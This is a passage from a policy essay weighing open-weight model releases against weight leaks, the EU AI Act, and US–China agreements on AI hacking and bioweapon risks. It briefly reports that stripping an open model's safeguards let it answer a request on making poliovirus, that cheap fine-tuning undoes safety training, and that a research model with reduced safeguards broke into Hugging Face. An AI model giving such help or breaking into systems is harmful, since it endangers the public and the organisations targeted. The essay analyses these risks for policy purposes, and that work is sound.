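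One problem is that testers would examine the model as published, while an attacker would use a copy without safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct. In response to the problem, MacCarthy argues that users can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to do without safeguards. It would be better for testers to remove an open model's safeguards and then test what it can do.

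The government could stop an American company from publishing a model that failed such a test, and the capability would stay private unless it leaked. If a Chinese model failed after its release, American hosts would have to drop it, but existing copies would remain and could still cause harm.

Market access could still affect attackers indirectly, if a Chinese developer wanted American customers enough to make its model safer before publishing it. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows that a developer can do this, whatever Moonshot's reasons were. The size of the incentive is uncertain. Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing, so if they left, Alibaba would lose some prestige and perhaps later sales, but no fees. Moonshot has more to lose, because it wants a share of what large hosts earn from K3.

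### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already makes access to its market depend partly on safety duties. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. That power could matter for a model like GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill comes from further training on a fairly small base.

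The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce the risks it poses to the Union as a whole. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to a Chinese company that offers its model in the Union, whether or not it publishes the weights. Protecting a model against theft makes little sense once its weights are public, so testing before release matters most for an open model.

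The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, demand changes, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers go further than the American framework, which is voluntary and covers only closed models.

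The Commission has the most influence over developers that do business in Europe. Alibaba runs a cloud business there and would have to take a fine seriously. A startup with no European office might ignore a fine, or block European downloads and keep operating elsewhere. Law-abiding European companies would then lose access to the model, while an attacker in Europe could still download a copy posted in another country.

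## Deliberate release and leaks compared

Rules on publishing and hosting apply to developers who choose to release a model. Weights can also spread against their owner's will, when an insider copies them, a customer breaks an agreement or a hacker steals them. Such a leak could put a leading American model on the internet before any Chinese developer had matched it. An American limit on open release can therefore lose its value through a leak at home as well as a release in China.

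### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers it approved case by case. Early the next month somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly as torrents, CyberScoop reported. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. Meta had no central server to shut down, because a torrent passes pieces of a file between the computers of the people who share it.

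The other well-known leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People spent several days guessing its origin, and one clue was that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. According to VentureBeat, Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to take the file down, but commented that the poster "might consider attribution".

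Both models leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own or their partners' servers, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often such a company's weights would leak.

### Incidents since 2024

No public report since the Mistral case confirms a leak or theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known incidents involve documents, code, conversations or access to a model.

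Anthropic had several leaks in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on 26 March that the company had left information about a coming model in an unsecured data store. That month Anthropic also accidentally published 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a group reportedly began using the model without permission through one of the company's contractors. TechYes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026) describes the group's members as part of an online channel that hunts for information about unreleased models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.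 The group could send requests to Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still block the group's access.

In May 2026, attackers who had tampered with a widely used software library got into two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential discussions about the company's technology.

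The absence of a confirmed weight theft is only modest evidence that such thefts are rare. If leading models leaked once every four years on average, the chance of seeing no leak in the 34 months since the Mistral case would be about even. At one leak a year, it would still be 6 percent. Some thefts may also have stayed secret. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that companies do not always have to report security incidents, and a foreign intelligence service that had copied a model would want to keep the theft secret.

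### How advanced the weights are

A leak can have no lag, since a thief could copy a model before its developer starts selling it. Neither historical case came close to that. Meta's LLaMA was not the strongest model available when it leaked, and OpenAI released GPT-4 later that month. Mistral had built its leaked model on Llama 2 and finished the main stage of training about four months before the leak. According to The Decoder, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, in most early tests, and on one test only GPT-4, by then ten months old, did better.

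Developers have deliberately published more advanced weights than these. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, it ranked second among the 67 models then in the general capability index described in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. In 2026, leaks could expose frontier models while deliberate releases lag behind, but that has not been the pattern so far.

A leaked model also loses its advantage once a Chinese developer releases an equivalent. If that takes five months, the leak gives attackers the capability at most five months early, though they may do a lot of damage in that time.

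An open-weight release is usually, but not always, followed by another. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months after GLM-5.2, and an attacker who had built tools around the older model could switch to the newer one. *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales* noted, however, that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025. Alibaba ended that gap when it published Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026.

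A thief who wants to build a successor to a stolen model needs more than its weights. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but few of the research methods behind it, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why those methods are worth stealing separately. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result. For a Chinese laboratory short of chips, a recording of an OpenAI meeting that revealed such methods might be more useful in the long run than a copy of one finished model.

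### Who can use them

Leaked weights can spread as widely as released ones once somebody posts them publicly. A spy agency that steals a model for its own use has no reason to post it. Such a theft could matter a great deal in a conflict between states, but it doesn't give extortion gangs or amateurs access to the model.

Even after a public leak, people who respect the law may hold back from using or sharing the model. Stanford researchers withheld the weights of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* observes that bad actors would use the leaked model anyway. The same would probably be true of a leak from Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank's lawyers would forbid its security team to run stolen weights, but criminals would still run them. Hugging Face, by contrast, could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in,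 because Z.ai had published the model under a licence that allowed it.

A leak may therefore favour attackers more than an open release does. The developer can reduce the imbalance by quickly giving more defenders access to the hosted version. Banerjee expects a company in this position to release its best model and outcompete any thief who tried to sell access, because the company's larger scale would make the model cheaper to run.

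Leaked models also come without support. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it supplied instructions for running the model, and seven companies were already offering access. Reputable hosts would refuse a stolen model, and its users would have to work out the set-up themselves. The lack of support was a small obstacle for the models of 2023 and 2024. Miqu, for example, had 70 billion parameters, and the leaked copy was quantised (its numbers had been shortened so that it would run on weaker computers). Volunteers soon produced an unquantised version.

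Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Miqu. Two servers can hold K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, according to Commey. If a closed model of similar size leaked, states and well-funded gangs could start using it soon, while most amateurs would have to wait for a host willing to break the law.

### Testing and responsibility

A developer that plans a release has a chance to test the model and change it. Commey notes that OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models the way an attacker might, and evaluated the results, before publishing them in 2025. But a developer may not use this chance. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They cite Meta, which published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its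 own safety framework.

With a leak, the thief decides which version gets out and when. It could be an unfinished model, or a research version with reduced safeguards, like the one that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. But leading American developers have often tested a model extensively by the time it goes on sale, so officials might know more about the dangers of a leaked Claude model than about those of an open release nobody had examined.

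It is also clear who is responsible for a release. Regulators can question Moonshot, and the European Commission can fine it. After a leak, investigators may find only an anonymous account. But Mensch identified the source of the Mistral leak as a customer's employee, and the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show whose copy it was. Prosecutors can charge an insider, and officials in Beijing have discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Punishment may deter future leaks but doesn't recover the leaked weights.

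### How much each route shortens the delay

Suppose that open releases provide an adequate substitute for a withheld model after five months on average, and public leaks after four years. In Commey's model of delay, these waits correspond to rates of 2.4 and 0.25 a year. The combined rate is 2.65 a year, so the average wait for a substitute from either source is about 4.5 months.

If better security ended all leaks, the average wait would rise from 4.5 months to 5, whereas if all releases stopped and leaks continued, it would rise to four years. For a model only a few months ahead of its open competitors, releases are by far the more important route.

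The average loss from leaks would come from a small share of cases. If a Chinese equivalent always arrived after exactly five months, there would be a 10 percent chance of a leak before then, and a leak would take away about half of the five months on average. Defenders who need three months to deploy protection would have a 78 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with 81 percent if leaks were impossible.

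These figures depend on the assumed four years, which nobody can derive from two leaks of second-rank models. They also depend on the two routes being independent, but in practice each would affect the other. A gang that can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to bribe an OpenAI employee. If the releases stopped, it would have more reason, and the wait for a leak would probably be shorter than four years. A leak could also bring forward the next Chinese release, because a developer in Beijing could train the leaked model further instead of starting from its own.

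### A model far above the open frontier

Leaks matter more the further the withheld model is ahead of the best open-weight one. That gap could widen if a developer made an advance that took others two years to match, or if Beijing stopped the most capable Chinese releases. A model that far ahead would also be a more attractive target, so leaks might come sooner. The table shows how the average wait for a substitute, in months, changes.

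| Average time to a release and to a leak | Both routes open | No leaks | No releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 5 months, leak 4 years | 4.5 | 5 | 48 |
| Release 2 years, leak 4 years | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Release 2 years, leak 1 year | 8 | 24 | 12 |

If a model's weights would be released after two years on average and leaked after four, ending leaks would delay their spread by eight months instead of two weeks. If releases still took two years but thieves succeeded after one on average, ending leaks would delay the spread by 16 months, and ending releases would delay it by only four.

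The difference matters most to defenders who work slowly. Suppose a Chinese equivalent will arrive after exactly two years, and a group of hospitals needs one year on average to protect its networks. Without leaks, the hospitals have an 86 percent chance of finishing first. The chance falls to 73 percent if leaks come once every four years on average, and to 49 percent if they come once a year. With yearly leaks, a government that stopped the developer from publishing the model but left the developer's servers poorly protected would lose much of the benefit of the restriction.

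Spending on weight security should therefore go first to the models furthest ahead of the best open-weight models, including those a company uses internally but has not yet offered to customers.

### What can prevent each

A company can do a lot to prevent leaks without China's cooperation. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly the third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. If that is right, a well-resourced intelligence service may be able to steal a leading model, but a criminal gang would usually fail.

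Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights are easier to protect than research methods because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas methods also exist in documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The size of the file also helps. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave those servers, copying out a model as large as Kimi K3 would take 156 days. A thief could shorten this by quantising the model first, and an insider might walk out with a disk, so the company also has to control who can enter the building and who can change its software. The two historical leaks suggest a simpler precaution of giving customers access to a hosted model instead of a copy.

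The highest levels of security would be expensive and could require government help, for example with vetting staff. But the US government can require them of American companies under US law, and they would be useful for a model far ahead of the best open-weight models whether or not a Chinese company did the same. If Chinese laboratories had closed models of comparable ability, however, they would also have to protect them, since a leak from any one laboratory would be enough to make that ability available to others.

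Security at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot stop Z.ai from publishing a model it has trained. Only Z.ai or the Chinese government can prevent the release, and the United States can only try to persuade them.

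## Whether the argument leads to agreement or to adaptation

If Washington can't stop Z.ai from publishing a model, it can seek an agreement with Beijing or prepare for a world in which anyone may have that model. People use the futility argument to support both responses. Gomes reasons that no country can contain open weights alone, and so proposes an international body that would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect restrictions to fail, but they want governments to concentrate on resilience, or reducing the harm that widely available AI can do.

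Neither conclusion follows from futility alone. Both need further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

### From futility to agreement

The argument for an agreement runs:

1. One state can't keep a capability from attackers, because a release anywhere puts it within everyone's reach.
2. A small number of states control all the developers that could make such a release.
3. Each of these states would be better off if nobody released the model than if everybody did.
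4. Each can trust the others to hold back, or can punish them if they don't.
5. So the states should agree to limit release.

The futility argument supplies only a premise, that unilateral limits on AI models do little while Chinese open-weight models remain available. That premise is as good a reason to want limits that cover everyone as it is to give up on limits, which is the conclusion the argument's supporters usually draw.

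Economists call this a weakest-link structure. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways that individual efforts can combine into a public good. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Keeping a dangerous model scarce works the same way, because if one state in ten is careless, the model is as easy to download as if all ten were. Hirshleifer showed that people neglect such goods less than ordinary public goods, because those who shirk can't still benefit from everyone else's efforts, as they could with an ordinary public good.

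Gomes accepts the first premise but doesn't want states to limit release. The proposal is instead to let weights circulate freely and have states agree on safeguards in the chips that run them, such as hardware features that verify what kind of work a chip is doing. The scheme would still need the main chip-producing states to cooperate and, as Gomes acknowledges, would have to deal with the chips people already own.

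### A game for two states

A simple game helps clarify the third and fourth premises. Two states each have a developer with a similar dangerous model, and each state decides whether to allow its release. Let *h* be the harm to each state if either releases, *b* the gain to a state that releases alone, and *c* the gain to each if both release. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one releases, it gets *b* − *h* and the other gets −*h*. If both release, each gets *c* − *h*, assuming that attackers who have one of the models gain nothing from the other.

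| | Both hold back | One releases alone | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 2 | 0 each | −1 for the releaser, −3 for the other | −1 each |
| *h* = 3, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 | 0 each | 1 for the releaser, −3 for the other | −2 each |

In both rows, a state that expects the other to release should release as well, because it will suffer the harm anyway and holding back would only lose it *c*. This is the futility argument, and it is correct for a state in that position. But both states would do better if neither released, a possibility the argument excludes by assuming that the rival will release.

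With the numbers in the first row, releasing yields −1 whatever the other state does, while holding back yields 0 if the other state also holds back and −3 if it releases. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. In general, the required confidence is *c*/(*c* + *h* − *b*). If the harm doubles to 6, a state needs to be only one-third sure, so an agreement requires less trust when the danger is greater.

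*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper about a race between states to build superintelligence, calls this structure a trust dilemma. It argues that verification doesn't have to be perfect in a trust dilemma, because the confidence a state needs is always less than certainty. The same holds here, as long as *b* is smaller than *h*.

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains by releasing its models, whatever the other does, so both release and end up at −2 when they could have had 0. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that is certain of the other's restraint still gains by releasing. A pact therefore needs enforcement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI competition in general as the same kind of dilemma, and gives the possibility of secret cheating as one reason promises lack credibility. Secret cheating is a serious problem for an agreement about training models,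 but a much smaller one for an agreement about publishing them, because an open release is public by definition.

An open release cannot be undone once it is detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can stabilise an AI agreement by stopping a cheat from building a large lead, which makes cheating less valuable. For published weights, a penalty would have to make cheating less valuable instead. One possible penalty is to end the pact. In the second row, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and then gets −2 in every later round, once the other state has started releasing too. If each new generation of models counts as a round, cheating leaves a state worse off if it values every round at more than a third of the one before. The two states could then enforce the pact without any outside authority, unless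 the first breach caused a catastrophe that left no later rounds.

### Which case fits the evidence

Events so far don't match either row very well. In both versions of the game, the leading American companies should respond to Chinese releases by releasing their own best models, but they keep them closed. They earn their money by selling access, so openly releasing a top model would probably cost them more than it brought in. American restraint therefore doesn't depend on trust in China, and a pact limited to the most capable models would require little change from these companies.

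Beijing seems to have judged the Chinese releases so far to be worth their risks. Chinese companies also gain more from open releases while their American rivals stay closed, because they face less competition for people who want to download a strong model. For China, then, *b* is probably larger than *c*, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Companies' payoffs also differ from their governments'. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Moonshot may bear almost none of the harm from an attack on a foreign hospital. The company may want to release a model that the Chinese government would prefer to keep off the internet, but the government can prohibit the release by law, so this conflict needn't prevent an agreement between states.

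The trust dilemma fits better for capabilities that would mainly help terrorists and criminals. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that the United States and China both want to keep such people from attacking their infrastructure. Common guidelines would also prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks a model from the country with the weaker rules. Chan wrote for an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Another participant, Zheng Lefeng, replied that the aim would be to limit these groups' access without holding back either country's own AI. If a state can keep the capability for itself and loses only the publicity and sales that come with publishing it, *b* is small compared with *h*. These are scholars' views, however, and agreeing that an interest is shared is much easier than stopping a popular product.

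Uncertainty about the danger can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that people tend to cooperate to avoid a climate threshold when they know where it lies, but often fail to when they don't.

Two states could each keep releasing AI models even though both end up worse off. Suppose that one of the next ten releases will cause a harm of 3 to each state, and nobody knows which. Each release then carries an expected harm of 0.3 to each state. If the releasing state gains 0.4, it comes out 0.1 ahead and the other loses 0.3. When both make one release, each gains 0.4 but suffers an expected harm of 0.6. If they knew which release was dangerous, neither would publish it, because the harm of 3 would outweigh the gain of 0.4. Better tests of what a model can do might therefore help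 an agreement as much as better inspection would.

### When a state thinks release does more good than harm

In both rows of the table, each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual release. Suppose instead that China puts the harm at 1 and the United States puts it at 3, while each would gain 2 from releasing. China then gets 1 if it releases, whether or not the United States does, and 0 if both hold back. It therefore has no reason to sign a pact, even if the two states trust each other or inspectors can verify compliance.

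The United States could try to change China's estimate with evidence of harm, or offer something in return for restraint. With these numbers, a payment wouldn't be worthwhile, because moving from mutual release to mutual restraint would leave the United States better off by 1 and China worse off by 1. If the United States expected a harm of 5, mutual restraint would be worth 3 to it, and it could compensate China and still gain.

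China's estimate may also be more accurate. Open weights have helped defenders such as Hugging Face, and many scientists rely on them. Qi Haotian, another participant in the dialogue, warns that broad limits could slow legitimate innovation and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A pact covering models less capable than the best open-weight ones would also burden both states while protecting almost nobody.

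The second premise, about the number of states, will also become harder to satisfy. Zheng thinks cooperation between the United States and China is necessary but far from enough, because AI spreads more easily than earlier strategic technologies. Under the weakest-link rule, each additional state makes the pact more likely to fail. If each state independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, a pact between two has an 81 percent chance of holding, and a pact among five has a 59 percent chance.

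### The case for adaptation

People who favour adaptation accept that unilateral limits fail, and think an agreement would also fail or come too late. They also assume that society can reduce the harm in other ways, at a reasonable price and before attacks become serious. If they are right, governments should spend money and political effort on defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define nonproliferation as any policy that tries to limit how many people or organisations can get powerful AI, including chip controls, licences and bans on open weights. They think it can't work for long because the knowledge needed to train models is already widespread, states can easily afford the cost, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering it. As the cost falls, governments would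 need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits.

Their other objection is that nonproliferation makes society fragile. If many products depend on a few closed models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit it in every product built on that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on keeping weights secret may also neglect other defences, leaving it poorly protected if they leak. And when only a few companies have the models, only their employees can do the safety research that requires full access.

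Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in measures that limit the damage whatever its source. Most of these, such as early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and help for software developers who want to use AI for defence, would be useful on almost any view of where AI is going. They also favour open model releases, so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend open releases cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could therefore accept most of their programme and still reject its support for open weights.

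In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that the best open models are "at most a few months" behind the closed ones. They concede that restricting access may help in the short run.

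In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan leave more room for temporary limits than the 2025 essay, which told policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but still don't expect limits to provide most of the protection. They call advanced AI transformative, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences today, to become central to it.

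The figure of a few months is a good argument against unilateral limits but a poor one against an agreement, because it measures how long an American limit lasts while Chinese companies keep publishing. If those companies stopped as well, the limit would last until somebody else could afford to train a similar model. If better methods continue to halve the computing needed about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 1.6 million in four years. A limit agreed between the United States and China might therefore last a few years, but probably not decades.

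### The case for nonproliferation

The opposite case appears in a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* lays out the reasoning behind it. The argument is that AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or create new pathogens, and some terrorist groups would certainly try. Society can't yet stop such attacks reliably, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people, so governments have to keep the models away from these groups.

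The three authors propose to do this by tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that make a model less likely to assist an attacker. Their strongest point against relying on resilience is that defenders must succeed every time, because even a society that recovers well from computer outages may not recover from a pandemic designed to spread.

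Chinese open releases undermine much of this plan, because American security measures don't cover them and users can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning. Closed models have a similar weakness when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Gomes cites an experiment that used OpenAI's service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Tracking AI chips would do more, since Kimi K3 needs at least two servers full of them, but only as long as dangerous models need that much hardware. Keeping AI from terrorists therefore requires China's cooperation, so the nonproliferation argument also supports an agreement.

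Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts all but the last step of the reasoning. The problem is that a government can have two different aims. It can try to limit who has the most advanced models at a given time, which requires control only over the largest computing clusters. Or it can try to permanently keep a specific ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, from people who would misuse it. The second aim gets harder every year, because a model that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

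Falling prices support the general point. According to figures Gomes takes from Stanford's AI Index, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of training a new model has not fallen nearly as fast, but an attacker who downloads published weights does not have to pay for training.

### Cyber attack

Adaptation has worked well in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge amounts of unusual input until it crashes. Attackers could use such tools too, but defenders know their own systems better and had more money, so the tools mostly made software safer. The change was still painful. Early computer worms did billions of dollars in damage, and for a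 while a 15-year-old could take down a major shopping website.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that automated detection of flaws tends to favour defenders. The experience of 2026 is less encouraging. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 advanced most in turning flaws into working attacks, while maintainers struggled to fix the flaws Anthropic reported to them. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance again and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. South Korea's banks weren't ready, even though they had more money than most hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for researchers who find flaws in their systems.

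An agreement on hacking would be hard to reach because hacking skill is closely related to programming skill, which is what most customers want from these models. A state that banned models with strong hacking skills might also lose its best programming models. If removing hacking data, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, works without making a model much worse at programming, states would give up considerably less by agreeing to a pact. But Beijing's acceptance of GLM-5.3 suggests that it thinks the gain outweighs the harm from hacking. Since most flaws have a fix, adaptation looks like the better main strategy for hacking, and delay is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to apply those fixes.

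### Biology

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker with a model's instructions still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can intervene at each of these steps. For example, they can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Toner also suggests stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. All of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

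The weaker part of their case is the 2025 essay's claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. But a model, unlike a web page, can answer follow-up questions and work out why an experiment failed. Toner quotes an OpenAI safety report on its Deep Research tool, in which the company wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A delay of a few months is also too short to prepare defences such as vaccines.

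Both the case for nonproliferation and the prospects for an agreement are therefore much better for biology than for hacking. A pandemic would cross borders, so China couldn't expect to escape the harm from a model that one of its own companies had published. The gain from publishing the dangerous part is also small. Few customers need a model that can help design a pathogen, and a developer could leave much of that knowledge out of the training data and still sell an excellent programming assistant. In the game, *h* is very large and *b* is close to zero, which is the easiest kind of trust dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose nonproliferation measures, including removing dangerous skills from models, but they allow limited exceptions, and biology seems a good candidate for one.

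Adapting to biological threats also requires agreements. Screening DNA orders restricts access to a physical input, but an attacker can order from any company that doesn't screen. The weakest-link problem then applies to DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. Suppliers should still be easier to police than copies of a file, because they need premises and equipment, and nobody can download a finished virus.

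### Combining the two

Toner proposes combining limited nonproliferation with a large programme of adaptation. Governments should prepare during what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its wide availability. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases of dangerous capabilities, or by forecasting those capabilities earlier. For example, if a Chinese equivalent arrives exactly five months after an American model, defenders who need a year on average have a 34 percent chance of being ready. If earlier tests let them start six months before the American model appears, their chance rises to 60 percent, without anyone having to withhold anything for longer.

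Jamie Bernardi and colleagues took a similar view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), calling adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. Limiting AI systems conflicts with adaptation mainly when the limit also shuts out defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is a game-theoretic model of release in which each round of delay carries a penalty. A laboratory that withholds its AI model from everybody incurs that penalty every round, and defenders never get to use the model. A limit that leaves defenders with hosted access avoids this, provided the model doesn't refuse their requests.

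Restriction and resilience also compete for political attention. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions tempt governments because a president can impose them on a few companies by decree, while resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies. Hirshleifer's work suggests another reason resilience is neglected. Some defences are what he called best-shot goods, where everyone's benefit depends on the single largest effort. For example, only one producer needs to develop a broad-spectrum antiviral drug or a fix for a widely used encryption library. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide such goods even more than ordinary public goods, since each can wait for someone else to act. Public funding is the obvious remedy, and states could share the cost even if they never agreed to limit model releases.

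Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. It could fail if progress is too fast, several dangers arrive at once, or someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to the last of these when it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. An agreement would be a useful backup in such cases, at least for the capabilities that society is slowest to adapt to.

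However, partly successful adaptation could weaken an agreement. If *h* is 3, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, two states that trust each other both hold back. But if better defences cut the harm to 1.5, a lone releaser gains 0.5, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Without enforcement, both states then release and end up at −0.5 each. That is slightly worse than keeping the pact, but much better than the −2 each would have suffered if the pact had broken down before they built the defences.

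## What an agreement on open weights would need and how far talks have got

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to open a channel for incidents, but they have not agreed on anything about published weights. A pact on open release would have to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what a developer must then do, and how each government checks the other. It would also have to address companies in third countries.

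### Which models a limit would cover

Governments often define powerful models by the computing used to train them, because they can estimate that before the model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on publication avoids this problem because testers can measure a finished model's hacking skill directly before the developer publishes it. A publication limit would also cover a model like GLM-5.3, which a computing threshold could miss.

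An agreement that set its limit by test score would also have to fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the software settings, because the same model can score differently depending on who tests it. Suppose the two governments had agreed to restrict any model that matched Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent on ExploitBench. Moonshot could have published Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent. GLM-5.3 would have been over the limit in CAISI's test, at about 61 percent, but under it in Z.ai's own test (54.4 percent) and the Japanese institute's (52.1 percent).

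The governments would also have to decide whether to keep the test secret. Developers can train for a test they have seen, but Beijing has little reason to accept results from one that only Washington has seen. American policy currently favours secrecy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of hacking skill, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. The same problem arises with nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, American nuclear laboratories have checked Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, working at the Top Secret level.

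### Who would test them

In both the US and China, according to Asia Society, the agencies that know how to test advanced models have little power. CAISI has more testing experience than any other part of the US government, but developers work with it voluntarily and it can't block a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations, though its first results on Kimi K3 came out in July. China's internet regulator can keep a model off the Chinese market, but no Chinese body has clear authority to assess the dangers of the most advanced models.

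If each government tested its own companies' models, it would have a reason to be lenient. If each tested the other's, Moonshot would have to hand an unpublished model to the US government, which accuses it of theft. Scher and colleagues suggest a solution for large training runs, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the developer's facility and neither could take data or storage devices out. The same arrangement could work for tests before publication, provided each side let the other's inspectors in.

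### Notify, delay, change or withhold

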